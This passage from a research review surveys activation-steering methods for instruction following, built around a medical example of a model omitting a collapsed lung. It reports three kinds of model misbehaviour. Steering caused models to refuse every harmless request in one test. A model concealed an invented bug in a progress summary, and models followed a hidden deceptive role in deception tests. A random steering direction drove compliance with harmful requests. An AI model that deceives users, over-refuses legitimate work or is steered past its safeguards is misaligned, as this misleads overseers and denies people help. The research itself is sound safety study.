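These methods often work. With PASTA, LLaMA 7B produced valid JSON 97% of the time, up from 60%, and gave the right content in that format 85% of the time, up from 55%. SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction from 42% to 51%. A later test on the same model used differently rewritten prompts and had a much higher starting point. The gain in that test was smaller, from 73.5% to 76.3%.

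### What emphasis costs

Emphasising an instruction can make a model follow it more often but do the task less well. With PASTA, the older model GPT-J produced valid JSON 92% of the time instead of 29%, but the share of answers with the right content fell from 25% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues also found that steering every attention head made LLaMA 7B worse at this task than no steering.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) measured the trade-off on maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in a set format.

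| Method | Right format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, factor 0.1 | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |

Kang and Kim treat 30% as SpotLight's standard target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used 10% throughout their own experiments, so the milder result is the fairer one. Even so, SpotLight cost four points of accuracy. Kang and Kim avoided this loss by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one at every token. Their method accepts the steered model's choice only if

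P_unsteered(steered choice) ≥ 0.5 · P_unsteered(unsteered model's first choice)

If the steered model's choice doesn't pass, the method steers half as many layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unsteered model's choice. This works well, but an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples did just as well on this task.

Emphasis can also make a model ignore part of its input. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight's target at 40%, the model described its deep sadness and did not discuss art. They explain this as a competition between the instruction and the rest of the prompt to influence the answer. Strengthening the instruction makes it harder to override, but past some point the rest of the prompt has too little weight to contribute the details the answer needs. Their own method was less prone to this, and the answer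 remained relevant even at a factor of 19.

The same problem occurs with refusals. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to emphasise a system prompt about refusing harmful requests, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also refused every harmless request in one test. Besides garbling text, steering along a direction can make a model less accurate. According to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B towards values stated in a prompt cut its accuracy on simple constraints from 30% to 15%.

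These results suggest that emphasising "work up the nodule" would probably make the model more likely to leave out the collapsed lung, because emphasising an instruction reduces the weight given to details outside it. The effect might be small in a model that usually gives a warning, since the instruction doesn't forbid one. With enough emphasis, the nodule work-up would get worse too.

### Training on what the model would say

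Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, changed what a model thinks about by training it on things it would say only if someone asked. If the J-space holds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, then teaching the model to talk about honesty when interrupted should bring honesty into the J-space even when nobody interrupts. They call this counterfactual reflection training, and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

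1. Let Haiku start on 10,000 tasks and stop each one at a random turn.
2. Insert a question that asks it to reflect, for example on what the most honest next step would be.
3. Have Haiku write a reflection while it can see 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and train Haiku to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

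The training never rewarded Haiku for acting differently in the tasks themselves, and nobody asked it to reflect during the tests. In one test, Haiku had to write a short progress summary after taking over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code. In the other, a system prompt gave Haiku a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as covering up safety problems before a launch, and a user asked an innocent question. A language model scored the answers from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (active deception).

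Gurnee and colleagues then found the words that had become more active in the J-space after training, selected those about ethics and reflection, and removed their directions from the activations.

| | Invented bug | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, with the words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, with the words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

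For the invented bug, removing the words undid most of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged. This is good evidence that the training worked mainly through these concepts. The evidence from the other test is weaker, because removing the words raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the benefit remained.

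The test with the invented bug is the closest case in this section to the collapsed lung. The model was asked only for a progress summary, and before training it often failed to say plainly that the bug wasn't real. After training, Haiku admitted that the bug was invented much more often, given the same request. But a summary that presents an invented bug as real is dishonest, whereas a nodule work-up that omits the collapsed lung can be accurate in every sentence. Training on reflections about honesty might not help there. A more suitable question for reflection would be whether the findings contain anything the doctor urgently needs to know. The test would be whether the model then mentioned the lung when asked only about the nodule.

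### Trying to bring back the collapsed lung

None of these studies tested whether steering restores an off-task signal. Some got models to use information they had neglected by highlighting facts instead of the instruction. When Venkateswaran and Contractor highlighted the relevant facts among distracting paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B's exact answers rose from 54% to 59%. PASTA raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming people's occupations from 73% to 95% by highlighting the first sentence of their biographies, which usually mentioned the occupation. In both cases, though, the question asked for that information, and the researchers already knew where it was. Users who already know which sentence contains an off-task signal don't need the model to report it.

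One could instead weaken the narrow instruction, which doesn't require knowing what the model has missed. *The Safety Operator* (2026) observes that methods such as PASTA and InstABoost only strengthen instructions, but the same formula works with a factor below one. In the example above, dividing the weight on the instruction by ten would raise the lung's share only from 20% to 22%. Any larger effect would have to come from the model following the request less closely, so it might also fail to work up the nodule.

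A direction that represents the change of instruction looks more promising:

v = average of (h with the open instruction − h with the narrow instruction)

One would compute v from scans that show a nodule and nothing else dangerous, then add it while the model evaluates a nodule in other patients, only some of whom have a collapsed lung. Because v comes from scans without emergencies, it shouldn't contain a diagnosis. If the model then reported a collapsed lung in exactly the patients who had one, it must have taken the finding from their scans rather than from v. The task-switch edit similarly made models answer from a fact that the written instruction hadn't asked about.

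### Just asking again

A doctor who wants to know about the collapsed lung can resend the findings to the model and ask for all the clinically significant ones. In Shin's tests, both this instruction and the external critic worked almost every time. No steering method discussed here has comparable evidence.

A second prompt also works with models whose activations outsiders can't access, including all the models Shin tested. Steering requires that access, and someone has to choose the layer and the strength. A poor choice may make the nodule work-up worse, whereas a separate second prompt leaves the first answer unchanged. However, the second prompt requires another run of the model and adds some text to read. With images, an open request may also produce more false reports, as it did with GPT-4o.

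For a hospital, the second prompt is clearly the better choice at present. Steering could become useful where a second request is too slow or expensive, or if it produced a single focused answer that still included warnings when needed. Its main advantage is in research, because a second prompt doesn't show what happened during the first run.

### What a restored finding would prove

Suppose steering does make the model mention the collapsed lung. The first thing to rule out is that the intervention supplied the finding. Instead of adding the same amount of a "collapsed lung" direction for every patient, one could multiply what is already there:

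h′ = h + (k − 1)(h·u)u

Here u is a unit vector along the direction that a probe uses to detect the condition, measured from a neutral baseline. Suppose h·u is 0.2 for a patient with a collapsed lung and 0 for one without. Adding 2 gives 2.2 and 2.0, so the model would probably report the condition in both patients. Multiplying by 10 gives 2 and 0, so if the model reported the condition only in the first patient, that report would depend on a signal that was present before the intervention.

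The effect should also be specific to the direction. In Guardieiro's tests, adding a random direction got Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests 83% of the time, more often than any direction computed from examples. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore examines which controls are needed before attributing a change to the concept a direction is labeled with. One of its controls is a direction built the same way but with randomly flipped signs. If such a direction also restored the mention of the lung, the model might be mentioning more things in response to any disturbance.

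With these controls, a successful restoration would show that the finding was still available somewhere in the model and could still be reported. It wouldn't show that the finding had reached the answer position in the unsteered run, because attention heads after the intervention can retrieve the sentence about the lung for the first time. Researchers could test this by blocking later layers and later tokens from attending to the findings and to any other tokens that might hold copies of them. If amplifying the signal still restored the lung finding, the information must already have been at the position where they intervened. If the lung finding disappeared again, the model had probably needed to retrieve it after the intervention.

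Restoring the finding through steering also would not explain why the model left it out. Strong enough steering might overcome an omission whatever its cause, so the weakest steering that works is more informative. Kang and Kim's check could help here, because it accepts a word only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of its top choice. If the restored answer first differs from the original at a word such as "also", and that word passes the check, the unsteered model was already close to raising another subject, though that subject might not have been the lung.

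If steering failed to make the model report the collapsed lung, that would be weaker evidence than a success. Du and Hu's direction for impossible questions strongly affected one model but had weaker or less consistent effects in others, and a direction that fails at one layer may work at another. Before concluding that the model had not represented the collapsed lung, one would want to show that the same intervention can restore it to the report in a run where a probe and a patch both confirm that the model represents it.
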